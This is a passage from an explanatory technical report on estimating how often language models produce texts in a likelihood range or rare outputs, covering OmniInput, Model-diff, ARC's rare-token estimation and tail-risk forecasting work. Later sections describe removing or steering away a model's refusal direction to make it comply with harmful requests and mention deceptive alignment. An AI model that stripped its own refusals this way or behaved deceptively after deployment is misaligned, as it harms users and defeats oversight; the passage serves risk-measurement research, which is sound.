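where all sums run over the bins up to λ. As before, the recall leaves out the unknown total number of good inputs, which is the same for every model with the same vocabulary.

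Suppose a model has three bins with these counts and ratings:

| NLL bin | rho(z) | r(z) | Precision up to this bin | Unnormalised recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 3.1 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 68 |
| 3.2 to 3.3 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 368 |

Raising λ includes more good texts but also more bad ones. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve serves as an overall score.

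If a second model has the same ratings but twice as many texts in every bin, it has the same precision at each threshold and twice the recall, so it ranks higher. But a sampler that covers only part of the NLL range gives only relative counts, so the factor of two could come from the unknown constants in the two separate runs rather than from a difference between the models. Precision is unaffected because the constant cancels. OmniInput describes aligning the counts from different models as a challenge and leaves cross-checking one model's samples on another to future work.

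### Which models came out ahead?

The OmniInput paper compared GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium, two OpenAI models from 2019, on texts of 25 and 100 tokens. It also compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on texts of 25 tokens. People rated 30 texts per bin.

At 25 tokens, the two GPT-2 models had high precision and their curves crossed, so neither was clearly better. At 100 tokens, both had low precision, but the curve for GPT-2 medium was almost always higher. Llama had higher precision than Llama 2 over a similar range of recall.

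With only thirty ratings per bin, chance alone can move the estimate by about 0.08 in either direction if the true average is 0.25. In a small check, two people rated the same texts in six bins between 3.5 and 4.1. The average ratings were between 0.19 and 0.26, and the standard deviation within a bin was between 0.01 and 0.05. The raters agreed fairly well, but the differences between bins are too small to show that lower-NLL texts were better in that range.

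The texts in a bin may also not be independent, as with the long film-review samples. Several of the printed Llama samples are variations on one sentence about refugees and "acceptable levels of personal risk".

The 100-token texts from GPT-2 small mostly repeated phrases and were not fluent. The developers speculate that how well a model generates text token by token may not fully match the negative log-likelihood it assigns to whole sentences. Alternatively, the sampler may have found atypical texts.

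Some of the 25-token samples from GPT-2 small contained company names with street addresses, and others had email addresses next to greetings such as "Good morning dear friend". The developers worry about leaks of private data, but they report that the companies and addresses they looked up did not seem to belong together, which suggests that the model made up the combinations. Comparing the email addresses with the training data would be a better test for leaks.

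### Text that is too predictable

The texts with the lowest NLL are mostly repetitive. At an NLL of about 1.5, GPT-2 small produced a list that repeats "grocery stores". At about 2.3, Llama 2 produced strings such as "At the tireless of the of the of the". Repetition lowers the NLL because a model can easily predict the next word of a phrase that has already appeared several times.

Longer texts have more room for repetition, so their lowest NLL per token should be lower. Suppose a five-token phrase has an NLL of 8 per token the first time and 0.5 per token after that. Repeating it to fill 100 tokens gives an average of about 0.9. The sampler for GPT-2 small only reached about 2.7 at 100 tokens, so it probably did not find the lowest possible value.

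At the other end, the texts gradually stop making sense. Around 5.5, the 25-token samples from GPT-2 small included lists of numbers and fragments of code. Liu and colleagues therefore chose ranges for Model-diff where the text was understandable: 2.0 to 4.0 for GPT-2 at 25 tokens, 4.0 to 5.0 for GPT-2 at 100 tokens, and 3.5 to 4.5 for the Llama models at 25 tokens.

Text in a suitable NLL range can still be poor. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) argue that a low NLL under a model such as GPT-2 large measures only how predictable a text is, not whether it is grammatical or coherent. They point out that the number of predictable but poor texts is combinatorially large. They criticise the use of NLL to evaluate diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, but the argument applies equally to a range of inputs defined by NLL. OmniInput's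 human ratings partly address this problem, since people can mark down predictable nonsense, but Model-diff's counts include it.

### Most of the texts are at the top of the range

The upper limit matters far more than the lower one because the number of texts grows quickly with NLL. A model that generates texts of N tokens produces texts with an NLL of z with probability proportional to rho(z) e^(-Nz), which is the T = 1/N case from the first section. This probability is largest where S(z) has a slope of N.

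Near the NLL of the model's typical output, raising the NLL by 0.1 multiplies the number of texts by e^(0.1N), where N is the number of tokens. The factor is about 12 for 25 tokens and about 22,000 for 100 tokens. Growth is usually faster at lower NLLs and slower at higher ones.

If the counts grow by a factor of 12 per bin up to the limit, the top bin holds about 92 per cent of all the texts in the range. Suppose people give an average rating of 0.9 to every bin below 3.9 and 0.3 to the bin from 3.9 to 4.0. A study that stops at 3.9 would report a precision of 0.9, and one that stops at 4.0 would report 0.35. Moving the lower limit from 2.0 to 2.5 would barely change the precision in either study.

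A study's result therefore mostly describes texts near its upper limit. Reporting results for several upper limits would help. OmniInput's curves do this within the chosen range, since each threshold λ acts as an upper limit, but the area under the curve combines the results into one number.

### How Model-diff counts disagreements

Call the two models A and B. Model-diff first samples texts to which A gives an NLL within the chosen range, weighting the bins by rho(z) so that every such text has the same chance of selection. It then computes the NLL of each text under B and takes the difference

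D = NLL_A - NLL_B.

A negative D means that A assigns the text a higher probability than B does. The procedure then repeats this with texts sampled from B, keeping the same definition of D. Liu and colleagues give the example of A trained on code and B trained on mathematics. A would give "i=i+1" a high probability, while B would give it a low one because it is false as an equation, so D would be strongly negative.

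Splitting each set of texts at D = 0 gives four counts:

| Texts sampled from | NLL under the other model | Name |
|---|---|---|
| A | higher | disagreement of B with A |
| A | lower | agreement of B with A |
| B | lower | agreement of A with B |
| B | higher | disagreement of A with B |

Model B "agrees" with model A on a text if B assigns it at least as high a likelihood as A does, even if their NLLs are far apart. For example, if A gives a text an NLL of 4.0, B agrees if it gives 2.5 but disagrees if it gives 4.01. Liu and colleagues allow thresholds other than zero, but use zero in their published ratios.

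### Putting two models on the same scale

The four counts are not directly comparable, because the number of texts drawn from each model depends on how long the procedure runs. Liu and colleagues solve this by using the texts that fall within the range for both models.

In their small example, A places five texts in the range and B places six, with four texts in common. B gives a higher NLL than A to three of A's five texts and a lower NLL to the other two. A gives a lower NLL than B to three of B's six texts and a higher NLL to the other three. The correct ratio, in the order of the table above, is therefore 3:2:3:3.

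Suppose nobody can list the texts, so a researcher draws 100 times from A's set and 300 times from B's. The expected results are:

| | Draws from A | Draws from B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 300 |
| Shared by both models | 80 | 200 |
| Disagreement | 60 | 150 |
| Agreement | 40 | 150 |

The raw ratio of 60:40:150:150 would make B's set look much too large. Dividing A's counts by 80 and B's by 200 gives 0.75:0.50:0.75:0.75, or 3:2:3:3.

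This works because 80 and 200 both estimate the same number of shared texts, each multiplied by the average number of times the researcher drew each text in that sample. Dividing by them removes the difference in sampling effort. The same figures also give the ratio of the two sets' sizes, (300/200)/(100/80) = 1.2.

The four numbers in the ratio add up to 11 although there are only seven different texts, because each shared text counts once for A and once for B. The ratio therefore doesn't divide the texts into four separate groups.

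To compare B with a third model C, the researcher can estimate the size of each one's set relative to A's and combine the two estimates. Errors in both estimates then affect the comparison.

Both models must also accept the same token sequences. GPT-2 small and medium share a vocabulary, as do Llama and Llama 2. Comparing GPT-2 with Llama would be harder because their tokenizers split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which makes its NLL per token an average over different units.

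### The ratios for real models

Liu and colleagues first checked the method on the eight-digit sequences, where sampling and enumeration gave similar ratios. They then applied it to three pairs of real models:

| Model A and model B | Tokens | D on A's texts | D on B's texts | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 25 | -3.95 to 0.15 | -0.15 to 2.55 | 1.00 : 0.02 : 0.01 : 1.03 (±0.02) |
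| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 100 | -2.25 to -0.25 | 0.25 to 1.25 | 1.00 : 0.00 : 0.00 : 29.84 (±3.14) |
| Llama 7B, Llama 2 7B | 25 | -1.85 to 0.15 | -0.15 to 2.35 | 1.00 : 0.01 : 0.01 : 1.61 (±0.07) |

The ± figure applies to the last number in each ratio and is one standard deviation over three runs.

Since the agreement counts are close to zero, the last number is roughly the ratio of the size of B's set to the size of A's. At 25 tokens, the two GPT-2 models have about the same number of texts in the range, and Llama 2 has about 1.6 times as many as Llama. At 100 tokens, GPT-2 medium has about 30 times as many as GPT-2 small.

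The thirtyfold difference in the number of texts builds up from small differences at each token. Having 3.5 per cent more acceptable choices at each of 100 positions gives 1.035^100, or about 31 times as many texts. The 25-token and 100-token results also use different NLL ranges, so the increase from 1.03 to 29.84 may not come from length alone.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models with higher capacity, meaning more weights or a more complex design, generally assign high probability to more texts. The evidence for this is weak. The two GPT-2 models fit the pattern at 100 tokens but are nearly tied at 25. Llama and Llama 2 are the same size here, so the difference between them must have another cause, such as the training data.

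A model that assigns high likelihood to more texts is not necessarily better. OmniInput rated Llama above Llama 2, although Model-diff found a larger set of such texts for Llama 2. The extra texts may be of lower quality.

### Why do the models disagree so much?

In all three pairs, each model almost always assigns a lower NLL to its own samples than the other model does. This pattern alone does not show strong disagreement, because the method selects texts to which one model assigns high probability, so two equally good models would produce the same pattern.

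Suppose each model's NLL for a 25-token text is a common value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that the number of texts grows by a factor of e^25 per unit of NLL, as it does near a model's typical output. Among the texts to which model A gives an NLL of 4.0, some have a lower common value that A's error has raised, but more have a higher common value that A's error has lowered, because there are far more texts at higher values. The average common value of these texts is 4.0 + 25 × 0.1² = 4.25.

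B's error is independent of A's, so B gives these texts an NLL of 4.25 on average, and gives a lower NLL than A does to only about 4 per cent of them. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so the ratio would be about 1.00 : 0.04 : 0.04 : 1.00. This is close to the published result for GPT-2 at 25 tokens, though neither model in the calculation is better than the other.

With 100 tokens, the errors average out over four times as many tokens, so their standard deviation might fall to 0.05. The shift is then 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, as before, but the spread around it is half as wide. B gives a lower NLL to only about 0.02 per cent of A's texts, which would appear as 0.00 in the table.

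These assumptions are crude, but they show that low agreement is expected and is weak evidence of either model's quality. The sizes of the two sets and the kinds of text with large differences are more informative. For the 25-token GPT-2 pair, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium gave much higher NLLs to some of GPT-2 small's database-like texts. GPT-2 small did the same for some of GPT-2 medium's texts about media decoders and PCIe, a standard for connecting computer parts.

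The comparison also covers the most extreme values of D. On GPT-2 small's texts, GPT-2 medium's NLL was up to 3.95 higher than GPT-2 small's, while on GPT-2 medium's texts, GPT-2 small's NLL was up to 2.55 higher than GPT-2 medium's. These maxima are weak evidence of which model disagrees more, because a single unusual text can set a maximum and drawing more texts tends to raise it.

### Choosing the better model

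To decide which of two GPT-2 models is better on 25-token texts, Liu and colleagues collected human ratings for texts on which the models' negative log-likelihoods differed by 0.6 to 1.0. If people like the texts to which model A assigns a high likelihood and model B a low one, then B's likelihoods for those texts are too low.

The texts from GPT-2 small had a precision of 0.56 and an unnormalised recall of 0.32. Those from GPT-2 medium had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.57. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 medium agrees better with people.

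The two precisions are almost equal, meaning people liked about the same share of the texts from each model, so the result depends on recall. Dividing recall by precision gives the relative number of texts in the selected band, which is 0.57 for GPT-2 small and 0.98 for GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 medium therefore does better mainly because more of its texts fall between 0.6 and 1.0. The two models have almost equal numbers of texts overall, so GPT-2 small must have more outside the band, and a wider band could give a different result.

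GPT-2 medium probably is the better model, as anyone would expect from its size. But this experiment doesn't add much evidence for that.

### When the models share few texts

The normalisation depends entirely on the shared texts. If the researcher draws a shared texts from A's set and b from B's, and these are a small part of all the draws, the relative error of the final ratio is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b),

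provided the draws are independent. With 1,000 shared texts on each side, this is 4.5 per cent. With five on each side it is 63 per cent, and with none on one side the ratio is undefined.

Liu and colleagues do not report the number of shared texts for the real models, but the results at 100 tokens suggest that it was small. In every text sampled from GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium's NLL was higher by about 0.25 or more, so both NLLs can fall between 4.0 and 5.0 only if GPT-2 small's is below about 4.75. The same applies to texts sampled from GPT-2 medium, with the models swapped. Most texts in the range have NLLs close to 5.0, so very few can be shared.

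The reported error gives a rough estimate of the number of shared draws. A standard deviation of 3.14 on 29.84 is about 10.5 per cent, as we would expect from about 90 shared draws on GPT-2 medium's side. The total number of draws was 100,000. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, so the real number of shared draws might be several times larger or smaller.

Even the 10.5 per cent is probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues report making the three runs after obtaining the parallel tempering results, so the runs appear to repeat only the final draws from a pool of texts that the Markov chains had already collected. If the pool contains three shared texts and the procedure draws each 1,000 times, the three runs will agree closely, but the result will still be based on only three texts.

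The pool may also cover only part of each model's set. In their appendix, Liu and colleagues show three low-NLL texts of 100 tokens from GPT-2 small, which are almost identical and all start with "Katotas draw hugs Move over love". Their NLL of about 3.1 is outside the range in the comparison, but their similarity suggests that a chain can stay near one text for a long time. If the chain for GPT-2 small stayed among texts that are also likely under GPT-2 medium, while the chain for GPT-2 medium did not, the ratio would be too high.

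Widening the NLL range would make more texts count as shared. But raising the upper limit would also add enormous numbers of less sensible texts, which would soon dominate the counts. Publishing the number of distinct shared texts beside each ratio would be a simple improvement. Until then, it is safer to take 29.84 as a sign that GPT-2 medium has more texts in the range, rather than as a measurement of how many more.

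### Detecting a copy with noise in its weights

Someone might copy an open model, add a little noise to its weights and present it as new. Liu and colleagues cite a public accusation of this as a reason for their next test. They made two copies of GPT-2 small and added Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in one copy and 0.00001 in the other. They then ran Model-diff on 25-token texts with an NLL between 2.0 and 4.0.

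With the larger noise, the original gave a lower NLL than the copy to almost all the texts, including those sampled from the copy. With the smaller noise, the pattern was similar, but the two distributions of D overlapped more. But in comparisons of separately trained models, each model gave lower NLLs to its own texts.

The calculation with random errors explains the difference. For two separate models, selecting texts by one model's NLL raises the other's by 0.25 on average. If the noise in a copy changes a text's NLL by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01, the corresponding shift is about 0.0025. The noise also raises the copy's NLL slightly on average. If this increase is larger than the shift from selection, the original has the lower NLL on both sets.

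The test shows that the pattern can distinguish a noisy copy from the separately trained models in the study. Liu and colleagues present the pattern only as a signal that could prompt further checks. They tested one base model and one kind of change. Someone who copies a model is more likely to train it further than to add noise, and further training would lower the NLL of some texts and could remove the pattern.

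Simpler tests may also detect a copied model. Anyone with both sets of weights can compare them directly, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would leave them almost identical. If only NLLs are available, one could compare the models' scores on a few hundred ordinary sentences, because separately trained models would be unlikely to agree on all of them to two decimal places. Model-diff would be worth the extra effort only if it caught copies that these tests miss, and the study doesn't compare it with either test.

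### Later versions and independent work

The Llama comparison described above comes from the preprint of OmniInput, by Liu and colleagues. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, lists experiments on GPT-2, DistilBERT and OLMo but does not mention Llama, so the comparison is best treated as provisional.

Web searches for the two methods by title found no public peer reviews, independent uses or direct criticism of either. Nobody completed a search of the papers that cite them, so such work may exist. Researchers are still interested in comparing models beyond fixed benchmarks. For example, Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) looks for behavioural differences in new models.

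## When does a language model need a Markov chain at all?

The counts in the last section all came from Markov chains, which can stay near one text for a long time. Unlike image classifiers, language models can also generate independent texts whose exact probabilities are known. These texts are enough to count the kinds of text that a model often writes. Chains become useful for texts that it almost never writes, though even there other methods compete with them.

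### Counting texts by generating them

The derivation below is original to this report. It uses *importance sampling*, which means drawing from a convenient distribution and then reweighting the draws.

A text of N tokens with a per-token NLL of z has probability exp(-Nz) under the model. Generate M texts, give each text in the chosen bin the weight exp(Nz), give all other texts the weight zero, and take the average:

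rho(bin) ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(N z_i), summed over the generated texts in the bin.

Each text in the bin comes up with probability exp(-Nz) and adds exp(Nz) when it does, so it adds exactly 1 to the expected average. The expected average is therefore the number of texts in the bin.

The two-token strings from the first section show this. The string "ab" has probability 0.44, and "ba" and "bb" have 0.28 each. About 44 per cent of draws are "ab", each with weight 1/0.44, and together they contribute 1 to the average. The other 56 per cent each have weight 1/0.28 and together contribute 2. The estimated counts are therefore correct for both probabilities, with one string at 0.44 and two at 0.28, but they exclude "aa", which the model never writes.

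A 25-token text with an NLL of 3 has a weight of e^75, or about 3.7 × 10^32. Suppose 1,300 out of 100,000 generated texts fall in the bin from 3.0 to 3.1. If they all had an NLL of exactly 3.0, the estimated count would be 0.013 × e^75, or 4.9 × 10^30. If they all had an NLL of 3.1, it would be 5.9 × 10^31. The estimates differ by a factor of e^(25 × 0.1) = e^2.5, or about 12, even though the bin is only 0.1 wide.

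Each text should therefore get its own weight. If the 1,300 texts are spread evenly over the bin, the correct estimate is about 2.2 × 10^31. Using the weight at the bin's centre for every text would give an estimate 22 per cent too low. With 100 tokens, the weights within the bin differ by a factor of e^10, and using the central weight would give an estimate too low by a factor of about 15.

The usual formula for the error of an average applies because the draws are independent. In the 25-token example, the relative error is about 3 per cent. The estimate is also an absolute count, so it avoids the unknown constant that made it hard to compare two models' recall in OmniInput.

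The weight exp(Nz) is correct only if the model generates at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, and if z includes the first token's probability. At other temperatures, the correct weight is one over the probability of generating the text at that temperature. A lower temperature would produce more low-NLL texts and still need no Markov chain, but texts with the same NLL would then have different weights, which makes the estimate noisier.

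### Outputs that direct generation rarely reaches

Direct generation fails where the model rarely writes texts with the output value of interest. Suppose a model's 25-token texts have an average NLL of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 100 tokens the standard deviation would be about half that, or 0.25. If the NLLs follow a bell curve, 100,000 generated texts would be distributed roughly as follows:

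| NLL bin | Texts of 25 tokens | Texts of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3.0 to 3.1 | 1,300 | 13 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | 7,900 | 15,500 |
| 5.0 to 5.1 | 900 | 3 |

Real models probably generate more low-NLL texts than a bell curve predicts, because they sometimes start repeating themselves. But the NLLs of longer texts still cluster more tightly around the average, so direct generation covers a narrower range.

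Wide ranges cause a second problem, because a few high-NLL texts account for most of the total weight. The average weight over all possible outputs should equal the total number of sequences, which is e^271 for 25 GPT-2 tokens. In the example, the average over 100,000 draws would typically be around e^143, nearly all of it from a few texts with the highest NLLs. The formula is still correct on average, but only because of texts so rare that nobody will ever draw one. The problem gets worse as texts lengthen, because the spread in the logarithm of the weights grows with the square root of N.

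For Model-diff, these limits may matter less than they seem. Almost all the texts in an NLL range are near its upper limit, so an accurate count needs many draws there and few elsewhere. If 10,000 generated texts were spread evenly over the range used for 100-token GPT-2 texts, 4.0 to 5.0, the relative error of the total would be about 7 per cent. Estimating the totals this way for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium would test the reported thirtyfold difference without shared texts. Generating a few thousand texts would be enough to show whether the two models produce enough with an NLL just below 5.0.

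### Rare prompts and rare completions

Safety researchers often want the probability of one kind of output, such as a harmful answer, rather than a whole histogram. Such an output can be rare in two ways. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the output is rare if few prompts cause it. A model that picks tokens at random can also produce a rare answer to an ordinary prompt.

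A sampler can search over prompts or over completions. If it varies the prompt, it needs a stated distribution of prompts, because "how often" a behaviour occurs has no meaning without one. If it varies the completion of a fixed prompt, the model itself supplies the distribution.

### Searching for prompts that cause a rare token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's top choice for the next token, when such prompts are rare. The prompts have 21 to 34 tokens, most of them drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The paper uses eight kinds of prompt, including hexadecimal strings, jumbled English words and fragments of Python code.

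Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts of each kind to obtain the true token probabilities. For each model and kind of prompt, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model about 2^16 (65,536) times, so plain random sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

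Their *Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling* uses a Markov chain. If p(x) is the probability of prompt x and M_t(x) is the logit of the target token, the chain's target distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M_t(x)/T).

At each step the chain picks a random position in the prompt and uses the gradient to estimate how each replacement token would change the logit. It draws a replacement with probability proportional to p_i exp(estimated change/T), where p_i is the replacement's ordinary probability at that position, then applies the usual acceptance rule. Gibbs-with-Gradients uses half the estimated change because it also chooses the position by gradient. This chain uses the full change because the position is already fixed, and it would accept every proposal if the estimates were exact.

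The samples then have to be turned into a probability. Wu and Hilton estimate the normalising constant of q from the same samples, and the result simplifies to a weighted share:

probability ≈ Σ exp(-M_t(x)/T) over the successful prompts / Σ exp(-M_t(x)/T) over all sampled prompts.

Suppose T is 1 and the chain records 500 successful prompts with a target logit of 12 and 500 unsuccessful ones with a logit of 2. Half the samples succeed, but the estimated probability is e^-12/(e^-12 + e^-2), or about 0.00005. The prompts with the lowest logits dominate the denominator, but the chain visits them least often. If it misses them, the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton report that the method used for the normalising constant made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps.

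The other three methods use no chain. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* adjusts the token probabilities separately at each position, using gradients averaged over many prompts. It can then draw independent prompts whose probabilities are known exactly. But separate probabilities cannot represent interactions between tokens, such as a target that appears only when the last two tokens are identical.

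*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* runs the model on 65,536 ordinary prompts, without searching for prompts that produce the target token, and records each prompt's vector of internal activations just before the final step, which computes the logits. It splits each vector into two parts, one along a direction important for the target token and one containing everything else. Combining every first part with every second part gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target.

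Recombining the two parts is valid if they are independent, and most useful if both contribute about equally to the output. In the ideal case, an event with probability 10^-8 needs about 10^4 samples instead of 10^8. If only one part affects the output, recombining them gains nothing.

The last method, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, is a simple baseline. It records how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these gaps, and extrapolates to a gap of zero.

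The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the published squared errors in log probability. A factor of 5 means that estimates are typically five times the true probability or a fifth of it.

| Method | Uses a chain | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | No | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | No | 11 | 12 | 12 |
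| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | No | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Independent Token Gradient | No | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | Yes | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The Markov chain was less accurate than independent draws on the smallest model, about equally accurate on the middle one and more accurate on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The ranking also depends on the prompts. On the four-layer model, the chain's typical error was a factor of 2.7 for prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", compared with 8.5 for independent draws. For jumbled Spanish, the chain's typical error was a factor of 9.0, compared with 6.4 for independent draws.

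A user would probably see larger errors than these in practice. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a correction curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens, and someone studying a behaviour too rare to observe has no such probabilities. The chain also made 50% more model calls than the nominal budget, which excluded burn-in, and both importance samplers need gradients in addition to model calls.

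### Why estimate without finding an example?

Quadratic Logit Decomposition did worse than both importance samplers, even with many more samples. Wu and Hilton conclude that its two parts are not independent enough. They are still interested in such methods because an importance sampler has to find at least one prompt that causes the output, which may be infeasible.

One example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen string, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of 2^-256. A method that uses a model's internal structure could in principle estimate the probability of a rare behaviour in the same way, even when no search can find an input that triggers it.

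In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post about the paper, ARC suggests that the estimates could also help reduce worst-case behaviour, including *deceptive alignment*, where a model behaves well in training and differently once deployed. Developers would train the model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophic output. With an importance sampler, this amounts to finding bad prompts and training on them, which developers already do. Training on an estimate from activations might also reduce failures for which nobody has found a prompt. So far, though, the methods have been tested only on single tokens in small models, and the activation methods did worse than importance sampling.

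### Rewriting the completion of a fixed prompt

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied rare completions in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They used TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million weights trained on simple children's stories, and had it write 100-token completions of one main prompt, "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". They estimated the distributions of the completion's log-probability and the whole text's readability.

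They measured readability with the Automated Readability Index:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters/words) + 0.5 × (words/sentences) - 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. High scores should be rare for a model of children's stories, so they are a harmless substitute for unwanted behaviour.

The chain cuts the current completion at a random point and has the model write a new ending, much as Karan and Du do. Its target is the model's own distribution multiplied by exp(-λφ), where φ is the readability score or the log-probability and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. The model's probabilities appear in both the target and the proposal and cancel, so the chain accepts the new completion with probability

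min(1, exp(-λ(φ_new - φ_old))).

With λ = -1, the rule always accepts a new ending that raises the readability score from 6 to 8, and accepts one that lowers it from 8 to 6 with probability e^-2, or about 0.14. The rule uses only the text of the completions, not the model's weights, so it could work through a commercial interface that lets users have the model continue a partly written answer.

Dorman and colleagues started with a weak bias and strengthened it in ten stages, once towards high values and once towards low ones. They discarded the first tenth of each stage's 400,000 samples and dropped any stage in which the parallel chains disagreed too much. They then used MBAR, a method from computational chemistry, to combine the remaining samples with 200,000 directly generated completions. MBAR solves the same kind of equations as the formula for joining histograms at several temperatures,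 but works on individual samples instead of bins. The result has no unknown constant because the unbiased distribution is the model's own, and its probabilities add up to one.

A comparison sample of 4.2 million directly generated completions used about as many tokens as the chains. It had few or no completions in the extreme bins, while the combined chains filled those bins and estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower. The chains also usually reached further with four other prompts, although for one of them direct sampling reached further at the low end of the readability scale.

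The extreme values are less certain than the smooth curves make them look. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. Nobody can check them against direct sampling, because it produces no completions that extreme.

Chains with a strong bias towards high readability scores often got stuck in repetitive text. One completion included a character called "Trurururu" and went on repeating "ru" dozens of times. The index treats such a string as one very long word. In a text of 40 words, adding 120 letters to one word raises the score by about 14 points. The bias was meant to produce text that is hard to read, but the high scores came at least partly from this weakness in the formula. The chains also showed that the model gives these strings a fairly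 high probability, although nothing like them occurs in its training stories.

Biasing a Markov chain toward a yes-or-no property doesn't guide it, because all completions without the property score the same, even if some are closer to having it. A study of unsafe answers therefore needs a graded measure instead, such as a count of suspicious words. The chain also rarely changes the start of a completion, because it would have to cut the text near the beginning and generate the rest again. This discards nearly everything that made the completion extreme, so the chain usually rejects the new one.

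The log-probability results could also extend the counts from direct generation. If P(z) is the probability that a completion falls in a narrow bin around z, then rho(z), which now counts completions of the fixed prompt, is about P(z) exp(Nz). Direct generation estimates P(z) well near the centre of the distribution, and biased chains could estimate it in the tails. Dorman and colleagues do not make this conversion.

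### Drawing rare answers from an altered model

Dorman and colleagues point out that a model trained to match the biased distribution perfectly would give independent samples, with no need for a chain. Even an imperfect match can be useful, because importance sampling corrects for the difference. To estimate how often a model p gives a harmful answer, draw n answers y from an altered model q that gives them more often, and compute

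(1/n) Σ p(y)/q(y), summed over the harmful answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, applies this to whole answers. The altered model comes from *activation steering*, which shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction while it writes. Here the direction is associated with refusing requests, and the steered model refuses less often. Angell and colleagues tried several versions on part of the data, chose the best, and drew 1,000 answers per query from it. The estimates generally agreed with those from far larger direct samples. The tests also covered flattery and made-up facts, and the advantage over direct sampling was larger for rarer behaviour.

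The choice of version matters because p(y)/q(y) is a product over all the tokens in the answer. Suppose each token adds an independent term to the logarithm of the ratio, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 200 tokens the logarithm's variance is 200 × 0.2² = 8, and it takes about e^8, or 3,000, weighted answers to match the precision of one equally weighted answer. At a standard deviation of 0.1 the variance is 2, and it takes about seven. The steering must be strong enough to produce harmful answers but weak enough to keep the two models similar.

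Pernice and Aranguri avoid these weights by extrapolating in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a 2026 forum post that was not peer reviewed. They mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, with those of a copy whose refusal direction has been removed. The mixture ranges from the altered copy at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend it to α = 1. For example, rates of 10 per cent at α = 0.6 and 1 per cent at α = 0.7 would give a prediction of 10^-5 for the original.

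They tested this on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, using only prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to tell prompts that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never do. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It measures how well each method ranks the prompts, and a method can rank prompts correctly while being off by a factor of ten on every rate. The importance sampler also drew from the fully altered copy, whereas Angell and colleagues choose their altered model to keep the weights manageable. Pernice and Aranguri cite a 10- to 20-fold gain over direct sampling for that optimised version. They warn that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

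### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A deployed model receives many different prompts, so the total risk depends on how both prompts and answers vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) accounts for both. For each query, it finds the *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

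Even if each of 100,000 queries has only a 10^-5 probability of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63 per cent. But a few queries often account for most of the risk, so the forecast is based mainly on those.

The method converts each probability p into a score, -ln(-ln p), which increases with p. *Extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

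On this line, -ln p for the worst query falls by a constant factor for every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose -ln p is 20 for the worst query in 100 and 10 for the worst in 1,000 (p = 0.0045 per cent). The line then predicts 5 for the worst in 10,000 (0.7 per cent) and 2.5 for the worst in 100,000 (8 per cent). A behaviour that a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss could therefore appear readily in deployment.

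Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. A single run of the model gives that probability exactly, however small it is, so this step needs neither a Markov chain nor repeated sampling.

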